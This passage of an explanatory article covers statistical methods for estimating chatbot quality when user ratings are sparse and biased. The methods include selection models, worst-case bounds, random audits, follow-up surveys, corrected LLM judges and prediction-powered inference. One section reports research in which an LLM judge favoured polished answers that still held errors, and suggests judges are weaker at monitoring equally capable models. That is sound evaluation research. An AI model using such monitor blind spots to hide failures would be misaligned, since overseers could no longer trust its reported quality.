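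Later work on recommender systems has tried to improve the estimated probabilities. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that correct them with a few randomly collected ratings, which are costly. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) finds that the estimates are often miscalibrated. For example, users may rate more or fewer than 2% of the items with an estimated chance of 2%. Correcting the miscalibration improved recommendations. Calibration wouldn't be enough for the invented system above, where an estimate of 1.6% for every case is perfectly calibrated but still gives 50% instead of 80%.

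### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a way to correct for selection that depends on the outcome itself. A typical use is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to satisfaction scores, the model says:

average score among raters = true average + c × λ

Here c measures how strongly satisfaction and willingness to rate are related, and is negative if unhappy users rate more often. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, depends only on the response rate. It is 2.42 when 2% of users respond, 1.75 when 10% do, and 0 when everyone does.

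To use the model, the developer needs something that changes how many people rate without changing how satisfied they are. Suppose a company randomly gives half of its users a more visible rating button. With the ordinary button, 2% respond and their average score is 4.58. With the visible one, 10% respond and their average is 5.25. The second average is 0.67 higher and its λ is 0.67 lower, so c is −1. At a 2% response rate λ is 2.42, so the true average is 4.58 + 2.42 = 7.

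The values of λ depend on the assumption that satisfaction and willingness to rate jointly follow a bell curve. The company has scores from at most 10% of users and relies on this assumption for the rest. A different assumption, that the average rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the response rate, fits both observed averages equally well and gives a true average of 6.2, so the company can't tell from its data which assumption is right.

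Without anything like the random button, the correction depends even more on the shape of the curve, and small changes to the model can change the answer a lot. Correcting thumbs ratings also requires a version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes, which has the same weakness.

### Two counts for three unknowns

All of these methods need information from outside the log, because for each topic the log provides only two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Those counts depend on three unknowns: the true quality, the response rate after good answers and the response rate after bad ones.

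Suppose 100,000 cases produce 800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down. At least three very different systems could be behind them.

| True quality | Response rate, good answers | Response rate, bad answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 800 | 800 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 800 | 800 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 800 | 800 |

Statisticians say that quality is *not identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. With ten times the traffic, all three systems would produce 8,000 thumbs up and 8,000 thumbs down. Splitting the traffic into 18 topics gives 36 counts but 54 unknowns. Even the random button from the previous example is not quite enough for thumbs, because it gives four counts for five unknowns: one quality, plus two response rates for each button.

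If good answers are equally likely to get a thumbs-up in every topic, and bad answers equally likely to get a thumbs-down, then ratings from two topics of different quality are enough to estimate the quality of each. For example, suppose one topic gets a thumbs-up on 0.9% of answers and a thumbs-down on 0.4%, while another gets 0.6% and 1.6%. The only response rates that fit both topics are 1% for good answers and 4% for bad ones, so 90% of answers are good in the first topic and 60% in the second. But programmers probably complain more readily about a wrong answer than people planning a holiday do. If so, the calculation will give the wrong numbers with no sign of an error.

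### The UltraFeedback experiment

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several of these corrections on data where they knew the correct result. They drew 5,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which each prompt has four answers from language models and each answer has a score from GPT-4. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% of the 20,000 answers did.

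Software grouped the prompts into 18 topics by similarity of meaning. The researchers then simulated users' ratings. Within each topic, satisfied users had a fixed chance of rating, drawn from between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users' chance was higher by a factor drawn from between 1 and 10, with a median of about 3.2. Everyone who rated gave a correct verdict. The methods received only the simulated ratings and the number of cases in each topic.

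The table shows six of the methods and what each one assumes about who rates.

| Method | Assumption | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Good and bad answers get ratings equally often | 26.2% | |
| Weighting by topic | The same, within each topic | 37.9% | |
| Topic model | The same, with small topics drawn towards the average | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Shared response rates | Unhappy users rate more, equally so in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
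| Separate rates, vague beliefs | Unhappy users may rate more or less, and it varies by topic | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Separate rates, firmer beliefs | Unhappy users rate roughly 2.5 times as often, and it varies by topic | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

Only the last method's interval contains the true 62.5%. It uses *priors*, statements of which values the analyst finds plausible before seeing the data. One prior is that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time, give or take a factor of 1.6. The other is that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, give or take a factor of 1.8. Neither is directly about how good the answers are. The researchers considered adding a prior that quality is around 60%, which would have brought the estimate closer to the true value, but rejected it because it would have assumed what they were trying to estimate.

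The narrow intervals in the table are more worrying than the wide ones. The model with shared rates overestimated quality by 22 points, with a margin of error under 2 points. Checking how well a model fits the ratings doesn't expose this kind of error either. The ordinary topic model predicted the observed counts almost as well as the favoured model, but its estimate of the true quality was off by 26 points.

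### Was it a fair test?

The favoured method did well partly because its priors were close to the truth. In the simulation, a satisfied user had a 7% chance of leaving a rating on average, and the prior for this chance was centred on 7%. Morandi and Viswanathan say they set this centre using historical data for the simulator. The complaint prior was centred on 2.5, not far from the simulated median of 3.2. The experiment shows that the method works when the analyst roughly knows how users behave, but not that a developer would have this knowledge.

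The researchers also repeated the test with stronger and weaker complaint bias, keeping the priors the same. The table gives the error of three methods in percentage points.

| Extra chance that a dissatisfied user rates | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Favoured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

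When dissatisfied users did not rate more often than others, simple weighting was almost exact and the favoured method was the worst of the three. The researchers say the favoured method "under-corrects" in this case, but a prior that builds in extra complaints should push the estimate too high when there are none. They report the size of the error but not its direction.

The table has no row for satisfied users rating more often than dissatisfied ones, although ChatGPT's ratings, 86% of them positive, are consistent with that. Suppose satisfied users of the 80% system rated four times as often, making 94% of its ratings positive. A correction that assumed dissatisfied users rate 2.5 times as often would then raise the estimate to 98%.

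The simulation was also easier than real life in other ways. About one in six cases got a rating, while the researchers estimate that 0.5% to 5% do in real products. The software couldn't fit 49% of the answers into any topic, and the researchers dropped them, so the corrected figure covers only about half of the traffic. In a real product, the unusual requests that don't fit any topic may well be the ones the system handles worst.

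To check that the result wasn't luck, the researchers repeated the main simulation 50 times with new random draws. The interval contained the true quality every time and was typically 40 points wide. The estimate was too low in 45 runs, with a median of 57%. The researchers attribute this to their deliberately vague priors, but a prior for the complaint ratio centred below the simulated value would have the same effect.

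For a real product, they suggest taking the priors from the dashboard. If 5% of cases get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, the developer doubles the thumbs-up rate to get satisfied users' response rate, 10%, and divides 10 by 5 to get the complaint ratio, 2. They acknowledge that this shortcut assumes a quality of about 50%, but they don't mention that it also produces an estimate of 50%. If satisfied users rate 10% of the time and 5% of all cases got a thumbs-up, then half of all cases went well. Any other pair of numbers gives the same result, because the shortcut always sets the response rate at twice the thumbs-up rate.

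Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the shortcut isn't circular, because the priors are vague enough to allow for any plausible quality. They check a range from 30% to 70%, which they consider wider than reasonable for a commercial product. But their main example of a deployed system had an estimated quality of 83%, outside that range. And because many combinations fit the ratings equally well, the data will do little to move the estimate away from the priors. UltraFeedback couldn't reveal this problem, since its true quality was not far from 50%.

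The method is still useful for a developer who has measured the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users in some other way. Without that measurement, its output is mostly the developer's own guess restated.

### Worst-case bounds

Instead of guessing, a developer can work out which values the data rule out. The cases with a good verdict went well, the cases with a bad verdict went badly, and the rest could have gone either way:

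share of all cases with a good verdict ≤ true quality ≤ 1 − share of all cases with a bad verdict

If 2% of cases have a verdict and half of those are good, then between 1% and 99% of all cases are good. The width of this range, here 98 points, always equals the percentage of cases without a verdict. The only assumption is that the verdicts are correct.

The economist Charles Manski has worked on such bounds since 1989. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that more data of the same kind doesn't narrow them, because every new batch of cases has its own missing verdicts. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) says that only a better kind of data can help, such as data with fewer gaps.

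Critics object that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose similar bounds for surveys in the 1950s and later gave them up for this reason. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often uninteresting in practice because they can't rule out zero effect. The critics are right about ordinary thumbs ratings, where the bounds might only place a chatbot's quality between 1% and 99%, which developers already know.

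But the bounds show how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions. If one team reports 38% and another 55% from the same ratings, the data can't show which is right, and the teams should be arguing about how users behave. Stronger assumptions narrow the answer but give others less reason to believe it, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Weak assumptions can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing for reasons unrelated to infection, such as careless record-keeping. Separating those cases from people who might have had a reason to avoid the test gave tighter bounds. Similarly, a company might show its rating button to a random tenth of users, a fifth of whom click it. Only 2% of all users then leave a rating. But the company excluded the other nine tenths at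 random, so bias can come only from the four fifths of the chosen users who ignored the button. If half of the ratings are good, the share of all users who would give a good rating lies between 10% and 90%.

Comparing groups can also help if their true quality must be the same. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose patients are equally likely to survive. The records put the chance of survival at 40–70% for the first doctor, 20–60% for the second and 50–100% for the third, so the shared chance must be between 50% and 60%. The third doctor's range is the widest, but it sets the lower limit. For this to help with a chatbot, at least one group would need far more ratings than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually collect.

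### How biased would the ratings have to be?

A developer can calculate results for a range of plausible biases instead of relying on a single guess or assuming the worst case. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. For thumbs-up/down ratings, the true odds of a good case are the observed odds of a positive rating multiplied by how many times more likely a bad case is to be rated than a good one. The table assumes that 50% of ratings are positive.

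| Bad cases are ... as likely to get a rating | True quality |
|---|---|
| half | 33% |
| equally | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 60% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 6 times | 86% |

A developer who is confident that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 6 can therefore conclude that true quality lies between 60% and 86%. This range is a quarter as wide as the worst-case range, and the developer has to defend only the upper and lower limits on the ratio.

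The range of 1.5 to 6 is harder to defend than it looks. It resembles the one that Morandi and Viswanathan take from industry surveys, but those surveys count negative responses for each positive one. That ratio depends on how many cases went badly as well as on how readily people complain. If a product handles 80% of cases well and still gets 1.5 to 6 negative responses for each positive one, its dissatisfied users are 6 to 24 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. A developer shouldn't use the survey range as an estimate of how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond.

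Rambachan and colleagues developed a general version of this analysis for selective labels, such as loan repayments. The analyst limits how much the unseen cases can differ from seen ones with the same recorded facts. For a chatbot without topics:

true quality = quality of rated cases + share unrated × difference between unrated and rated cases

If quality is 50% among rated cases, 98.4% of cases are unrated, and quality among the unrated cases is at most 10 points higher or lower, then overall quality lies between 40% and 60%. Setting the difference to zero gives the usual assumption that the missing ratings don't matter, and allowing any difference gives the worst-case bounds.

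The limits can also come from a *proxy*, a rougher outcome that exists for every case. A bank might use defaults on credit cards to learn about people who never got a mortgage. A chatbot developer might use a program that predicts from a conversation whether the user was satisfied. Suppose the program's predictions match 90% of the ratings, and it classifies 75% of the unrated conversations as good. If it is also right about 90% of the unrated conversations, then between 65% and 85% of those went well. But it may well be less accurate on them, because a user who says nothing provides less evidence.

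Sensitivity analysis is often most useful for finding how large a bias would overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They calculated the "breakdown" level, which is how much seen and unseen applicants would have to differ for the gap in accuracy to vanish. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

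The same calculation works for comparing two versions of a chatbot. When the share of ratings that are positive rises from 50% to 60%, as it did for the more agreeable version described earlier, the breakdown level is a 1.5-fold increase in how likely satisfied users are to rate, relative to dissatisfied users.

Liu and colleagues look for conclusions about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness that hold whatever the missing outcomes are. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, their method can show that the current algorithm is not among the best available, whatever those outcomes are. In that case, it produces a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair, again whatever the missing outcomes are. To get one exact answer instead of a range, they too have to assume that outcomes are missing at random. The work is still theoretical, but they are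 preparing applications to real data.

A developer can apply the idea to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without the mathematics. If 800 of 100,000 cases drew a justified complaint, at least 0.8% of cases failed. If a repair is worth making at a failure rate of 0.5%, the developer can decide to make it without estimating anything about the users who gave no feedback.

### Reporting more than one number

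Managers like a single number, and Manski observes that scientists face similar pressure because the public rewards simple analyses that lead to clear recommendations. A more honest report can still be short. For the invented system with 1,600 ratings, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases covered | 100,000 answered requests, not counting refusals |
| Verdicts | 1,600 ratings, 50% positive, with a margin of 2.5 points |
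| Quality with no assumption about unrated cases | 0.8% to 99.2% |
| Assumption | Bad cases are 1.5 to 6 times as likely to get a rating |
| Grounds for it | Where the range comes from, and for which product |
| Quality under that assumption | 60% to 86%, or 58% to 87% with sampling error |
| Breakdown point | Quality reaches the 75% target only if the ratio is at least 3 |

Teams will probably be most tempted to leave out the line on grounds. If they guessed, they should tell the reader. They should also report whether users can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because every range in the table depends on the ratings being correct.

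A team can still make decisions with a range. Suppose an older version has a known quality of 75% and the new one's quality is between 60% and 86%. Switching could lose the team up to 15 points, while keeping the old version could mean missing a gain of up to 11. Manski recommends the choice with the smaller worst loss, a rule called *minimax regret*, which here means keeping the old version. With good evidence that the ratio is close to 4, the team would estimate the new version's quality at about 80% and switch.

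## What further data would fill the gap?

The most reliable way to find out how often a system fails is to review a random sample of all its cases, including those without feedback. Reviewing 400 cases typically puts the estimate within about 4 percentage points of the truth, provided the reviewers judge correctly. But a sample that size will miss most kinds of rare failure, and it can't include cases that were never logged.

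### Reviewing cases at random

The margin of error of a random audit depends on how many cases the reviewers read and on quality itself:

margin = 1.96 × √(quality × (1 − quality) / cases reviewed)

At 80% quality and 400 cases, the margin is 3.9 points. The response rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the audit works equally well whether a tenth of users leave ratings or none do. The amount of traffic hardly matters either, since 400 random cases give nearly the same margin for a billion conversations as for 100,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

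Detecting rare failures requires much larger samples. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 random cases, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, about one in 20 samples of that size would contain no failures. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a month could therefore pass such an audit and still fail in 10,000 of them.

Reviewers can find more failures for the same work by reading a larger share of the suspicious cases. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a complaint. Reviewers read 200 of those and find 120 failures (60%), then read 200 of the other 98,000 and find 10 (5%). To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer weights each rate by its group's share of the traffic, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5%, or 6.1%. A random sample of 400 from all the conversations would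 have found only about 24 failures, but its estimate of the overall rate would have been slightly more precise.

Audits are slow. A tax adviser who needs 15 minutes to check an answer would spend 100 hours checking 400. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly pass one failure in five, a system that succeeds in 80% of cases will seem to succeed in 84%. The developer can have two people review some of the same cases to see how often they disagree, but this won't reveal mistakes that both make.

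### Asking users who stayed silent

A reviewer who reads the translator's conversation can check the tax form, but can't tell whether she used it or what happened next. The developer has to ask her to find that out.

Survey statisticians have done this since Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed it in a 1946 article, reprinted as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004). A survey organisation first sends everyone a cheap questionnaire by post. It then sends interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and uses their answers to represent that whole group.

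The same method works for the invented chatbot that handles 80% of cases well but gets only 1,600 ratings from 100,000 cases, half of them positive. Suppose the developer contacts 500 of the 98,400 silent users at random, all of them answer, and 402 say the chatbot helped. The estimate is then

0.016 × 50% + 0.984 × 80.4% = 79.9%

with a margin of about 3.4 points. The 500 answers correct an error of 30 points that another million ratings would have left in place.

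Statistical agencies still use the method, mainly to save money. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) explains that it lets an organisation concentrate its effort on fewer people and adapt its approach to them. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

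Some people in the follow-up sample won't answer either. Suppose only 300 of the 500 do, and 240 of them say the chatbot helped. If the other 200 were all satisfied, the overall quality would be 87%, and if none were, it would be 48%. That range is wide, but without the follow-up it ran from 0.8% to 99.2%. To get a single number, the developer has to assume that the people who still haven't answered resemble those who did. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes the equivalent assumption for businesses, treating the remaining gaps as missing at random.

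Persuading almost everyone in a small sample to respond is therefore better than sending reminders to everyone. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two states that received more than 50,000 replies, but from only 27% and 39% of the people surveyed. The researchers then randomly selected 1,300 non-respondents and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and over 90% answered. If 90% of the chatbot's 500 silent users answered and 80% of those were satisfied, overall quality would lie between 72% and 81%, whatever the rest thought.

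The timing of the questions also matters. The translator could report the letter from the tax office only in a survey sent months later, and by then she might have forgotten which chatbot she used. When users never discover a mistake, the developer still needs an expert to find it.

### Using a language model as a judge

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can assess every conversation for far less than a tax adviser would charge. But it makes mistakes, so its raw count of failures is usually wrong. A developer who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the count.

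Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations as failures. People have checked a random sample of its work and found that it catches 70% of real failures and correctly clears 95% of successes, so it raises a false alarm on 5% of them. The flags are then a mixture:

10% = 70% × failure rate + 5% × (1 − failure rate)

Solving this gives

failure rate = (10% − 5%) / (70% − 5%) = 7.7%

In 10,000 conversations, the judge catches 538 of about 769 failures and wrongly flags 462 of the 9,231 successes, for a total of 1,000 flags. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, so the raw count overstates the failure rate. If the true failure rate were 30%, the same judge would flag only 24.5% of conversations, an underestimate.

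Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction.

Measuring the judge's false-alarm rate accurately is especially important when failures are rare. If that rate were 8% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would be 3.2% instead of 7.7%. If the judge caught 60% of failures instead of 70%, the corrected rate would rise only to 9.1%.

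If people have to check some cases anyway, the developer could use their verdicts and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the human verdicts alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers can be more precise only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge qualifies depends on the task too.

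### Prediction-powered inference

A different way of combining the two kinds of verdict starts from the judge's average over all conversations and adjusts it by the average error in the checked ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. For a failure rate, their estimate is

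failure rate = judge's rate on all cases − (judge's rate − human rate on the checked cases)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of all conversations. In a random sample of 400, it flags 41 and people find 33 failures, so it overcounts by 2 points there. The estimate is 10% − 2%, or 8%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / cases checked + variance of the judge's verdicts / all cases)

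With millions of conversations, the second term is nearly zero, and the margin depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. A judge that was always wrong by the same amount would still be usable. The method needs no assumption about how the judge works, but its basic form requires the checked cases to come from the same population as the rest.

A later version, PPI++, gives less weight to the judge's grades when the judge is unreliable. The table shows the margins of error for the judge in the example if people check 400 random cases and the judge grades a very large number.

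| Method | Margin of error on a failure rate of 7.7% |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 2.6 points |
| Corrected judge | 3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.1 points |

For this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does help. With it, 400 cases reviewed by people give the same precision as 600 would without the judge. That saves 50 hours of a tax adviser's time, but the adviser still has to review the 400 cases.

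### Checking the wrong conversations

Prediction-powered inference goes badly wrong if the judge is checked on conversations with complaints, where failures are easy to find. If half of the checked cases were failures, the same judge would flag 37.5% of them, an undercount of 12.5 points. Adding those 12.5 points to the judge's rate for all traffic would give an estimate of 22.5%, about three times the true rate.

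The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 7.7%, because it uses only the judge's error rates and not the share of failures in the checked sample. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But they assume that the judge catches the same share of failures in the checked sample as elsewhere, which is doubtful for complaints. A user who writes "that's the wrong form" makes the failure easier for the judge to detect. If the judge catches 90% of failures with a complaint but 70% of all failures, a developer who uses the 90% will estimate a failure rate of 5.9% and overrate the system.

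Reusing the judge's error rates for a new model is risky for a similar reason. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores judges by the share of right answers they accept plus the share of wrong answers they reject, minus one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one subject, correcting with the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

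An invented example shows how this could happen with a chatbot. The old version fails in 7.7% of cases, and the judge flags 10%. The new version fails in 10% of cases but writes more persuasively, so the judge catches only 40% of its failures and flags 8.5% of its conversations. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the old version gives an estimated failure rate of 5.4%, which makes the worse version seem better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy on each model separately before using the same error rates for both, though this takes some of the labour the judge was supposed to save.

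### Fixes that judges fail to recognise

LLM judges may also be weakest where users know something the judge doesn't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a judge can recognise an answer that a model corrected after user feedback.

The experiment started with 500 hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and answers by OpenAI's model o3. Gemini 3 Flash then produced 2,000 faulty answers by inserting four kinds of errors, such as naming the wrong programming library or leaving out a crucial detail. For each error, it also wrote a short message, like one a user might send, explaining how to fix it. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised every faulty answer once with the message and once without it.

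With the messages, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without them, and Qwen3-8B fixed about 80%, up from under half. In the same test on 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public collections of conversations, the messages raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

They then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

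| Errors | Model that revised the answers | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 55% |
| Inserted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 81% |
| From real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| From real feedback | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

On the 215 real cases from Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the answer that still had the problem 63% of the time. But when the inserted errors were the only difference, it preferred o3's original answers to the faulty versions at least 96% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that polish distracts the judge, because revisions without feedback tended to improve style, while those with feedback tended to improve content.

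The 34% is uncertain because some of the answers counted as fixed may not have been better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also used to decide which revisions had fixed the problem, this time with access to the feedback. A human check agreed well with its decisions on the inserted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on the real feedback (kappa 0.24). The 55% for inserted errors is stronger evidence, and it is still close to chance.

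The judge also did better on the smaller model's answers, probably because problems that were hard for Qwen3-8B were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that a judge is less useful for monitoring a model about as capable as itself, and a company with a new flagship model would usually have to use a judge that way. The judge compared two answers in the test, so the results don't show how many failures it would miss when grading answers one at a time. A developer can find that out only by having people check some of the conversations in which nobody complained.

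### Answering some refused requests

Experts can review a random sample of refused requests and decide which were legitimate. This measures how often the filter's refusals are wrong, but not how good the missing answers would have been. To measure that, the developer can have the model answer the requests privately and have experts grade the answers. Outsiders never receive these answers, so they can't misuse them, but they also can't report whether the answers worked.

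For low-risk topics, the developer can also answer a small random share of the requests it would normally refuse. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 harmless-looking tax questions a month, and the developer answers 200 of them at random. If experts judge 170 of the answers to be good, the filter is preventing about 8,500 good answers a month, give or take about 500. Weighting is possible here because each request had a known 2% chance of getting through, which a fixed filter doesn't provide.

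How long such an experiment should last is partly a mathematical question. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a decision maker who faces a series of people and can accept or reject each one. The model works like this:

- Accepting someone earns 1 − c if it turns out well and costs c if it turns out badly.
- Rejecting someone earns nothing and teaches the decision maker nothing.
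- The decision maker doesn't know the success rate and updates an estimate of it after each acceptance.

If c is 0.8, a bad answer does four times as much harm as a good one does good, so answering is worthwhile only if at least 80% of answers are good. A developer who knew the true rate would compare it with 80%. But when the estimate is uncertain, it can be worth answering even if the rate so far is somewhat below 80%, because a developer who stopped after an early run of bad luck would never learn that the true rate was high enough. Wei proves that the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Once the expected gain from continuing falls to zero, the developer should stop permanently.

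That result applies when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If the decision maker cares only about the average over an unlimited future, the best policy never entirely stops accepting people, because a few bad outcomes don't affect that average but a mistaken refusal lasts forever. Real developers have limited time, and their models and users change, so it is more realistic to give later rewards less weight. The calculation also treats everyone as alike, but a developer would have to run it separately for tax forms and medicine doses.

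Wei sets the value of a rejection to zero because nobody can observe what would have happened. The value of refusing a legitimate request is probably negative, which is an argument for experimenting more. But a bad outcome can do much more harm, and it may harm someone who never agreed to take part. No amount of knowledge about false alarms would justify answering a random 2% of requests for help with a biological weapon. Even with tax questions, the developer should warn users that the answer may be unreliable and stop early if people come to harm.

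### Planting errors and testing live servers

A random audit of the log can't find events missing from it. Developers can measure some of these losses by causing errors themselves. If engineers crash the app 200 times on test phones and 150 of the crashes appear in the log, the log captures 75% of them. At that rate, 300 recorded crashes from customers suggest that about 400 happened. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test phones resemble customers' phones, and engineers tend to have new phones and fast connections.

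A developer could also test its reviewers by mixing 50 conversations with known mistakes into the ones they read and counting how many they catch. It shouldn't plant wrong tax advice in real customers' conversations.

Developers can look for server faults by sending test questions with known answers through the same system customers use. After the three bugs of August 2025, Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on production systems to catch faults such as the routing error.

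As with complaints, small faults would be hard to spot. Suppose the developer sends one test question a minute, or 1,440 a day, and a healthy system gets 20% of them wrong. That makes 288 mistakes a day, with chance variation of about 15 either way. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and fail twice as often, that adds about 2 mistakes a day, too few to notice. If 16% go there, it adds about 46, which is enough to notice. Easier questions would help, since a healthy system would rarely get them wrong and even a few mistakes would be a warning. Recording which server answered each question would help even more.

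The tests also have to start separate conversations, as different users would. At Anthropic, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so a test program that kept a single conversation open could have reached only a healthy server for the whole month.

### Estimating failures that nobody found

Developers can estimate how many failures they have missed with *capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

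Suppose users report 60 failures and an audit finds 100, and 20 failures appear in both lists. The audit found a third of the reported failures. If it also found a third of all the others, there are 300 failures in total:

total = reported × audited / in both = 60 × 100 / 20 = 300

The developer has seen 140 different failures, so about 160 of the estimated 300 remain unseen. Because the overlap is only 20, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 200 to 400.

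The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases, because those cases inflate the overlap. Suppose there are 600 failures, 100 obvious and 500 subtle. Users report 40 obvious and 20 subtle failures, while the audit finds 44 obvious and 56 subtle ones. By chance, about 18 obvious and 2 subtle failures will be in both lists. The developer again sees 60 failures from users, 100 from the audit and 20 in both, and estimates a total of 300, half the true number.

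The estimate can also be too high if people who complain to customer service feel no need to complain again in an app-store review, because the two lists will then overlap less than they would by chance.

A random audit with perfect reviewers avoids the problem of easy cases, but it also makes capture–recapture unnecessary. If the reviewers read a random third of all conversations and found 100 failures, the developer could multiply by three to estimate the total. Capture–recapture is more useful for two sources with unknown coverage, such as customer-service tickets and bug reports, but even there it mostly gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Developers can also struggle to tell whether two vague complaints describe the same failure.

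### Reading conversations without exposing people

A random audit requires someone to read messages from people who didn't ask for help, which Anthropic's privacy controls restrict. A company could audit only users who have given general consent, but then the sample would be random only among people willing to share their data.

A developer could pick 500 conversations at random and ask each user for permission to read that one. If 400 agree and reviewers judge that 320 of those conversations went well, then between 64% and 84% of the full sample went well. The range is 20 percentage points wide because the 100 unread conversations could all have gone badly or all have gone well.

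Software could also read the conversations and show staff only aggregate results. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group without personal details. Clio hides groups with too few users. Anthropic used it to look for mistakes by its safety filters and found, for example, that the filters had flagged harmless requests from job seekers for help with their CVs. Anthropic has since used Clio for regular reports on how people use Claude at work.

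Other companies have taken similar approaches. In Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT use, a language model classified the messages so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The same year, researchers at Google proposed a system called Urania, which adds *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the results would be almost the same if any one person's conversation were missing.

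These systems can reveal that a filter often blocks a certain kind of request, or that users keep rephrasing their questions about tax. They are much less useful for rare failures. If one person's conversation can barely change the results, a mistake that only one person encountered will barely affect them either. The totals also depend on a language model's judgement, and to correct them, people have to read some conversations and measure the model's error rates. A company can reduce the number of private conversations its staff read to a few hundred, but it probably can't get a trustworthy failure rate if they read none.

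Money and staff are limits too. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of hiring people with the right skills among the obstacles to monitoring, and treat the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question. A few hundred expert reviews a month would be a small expense for a product with millions of users, but they might cost a small company more than its product earns.

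### What EU law requires

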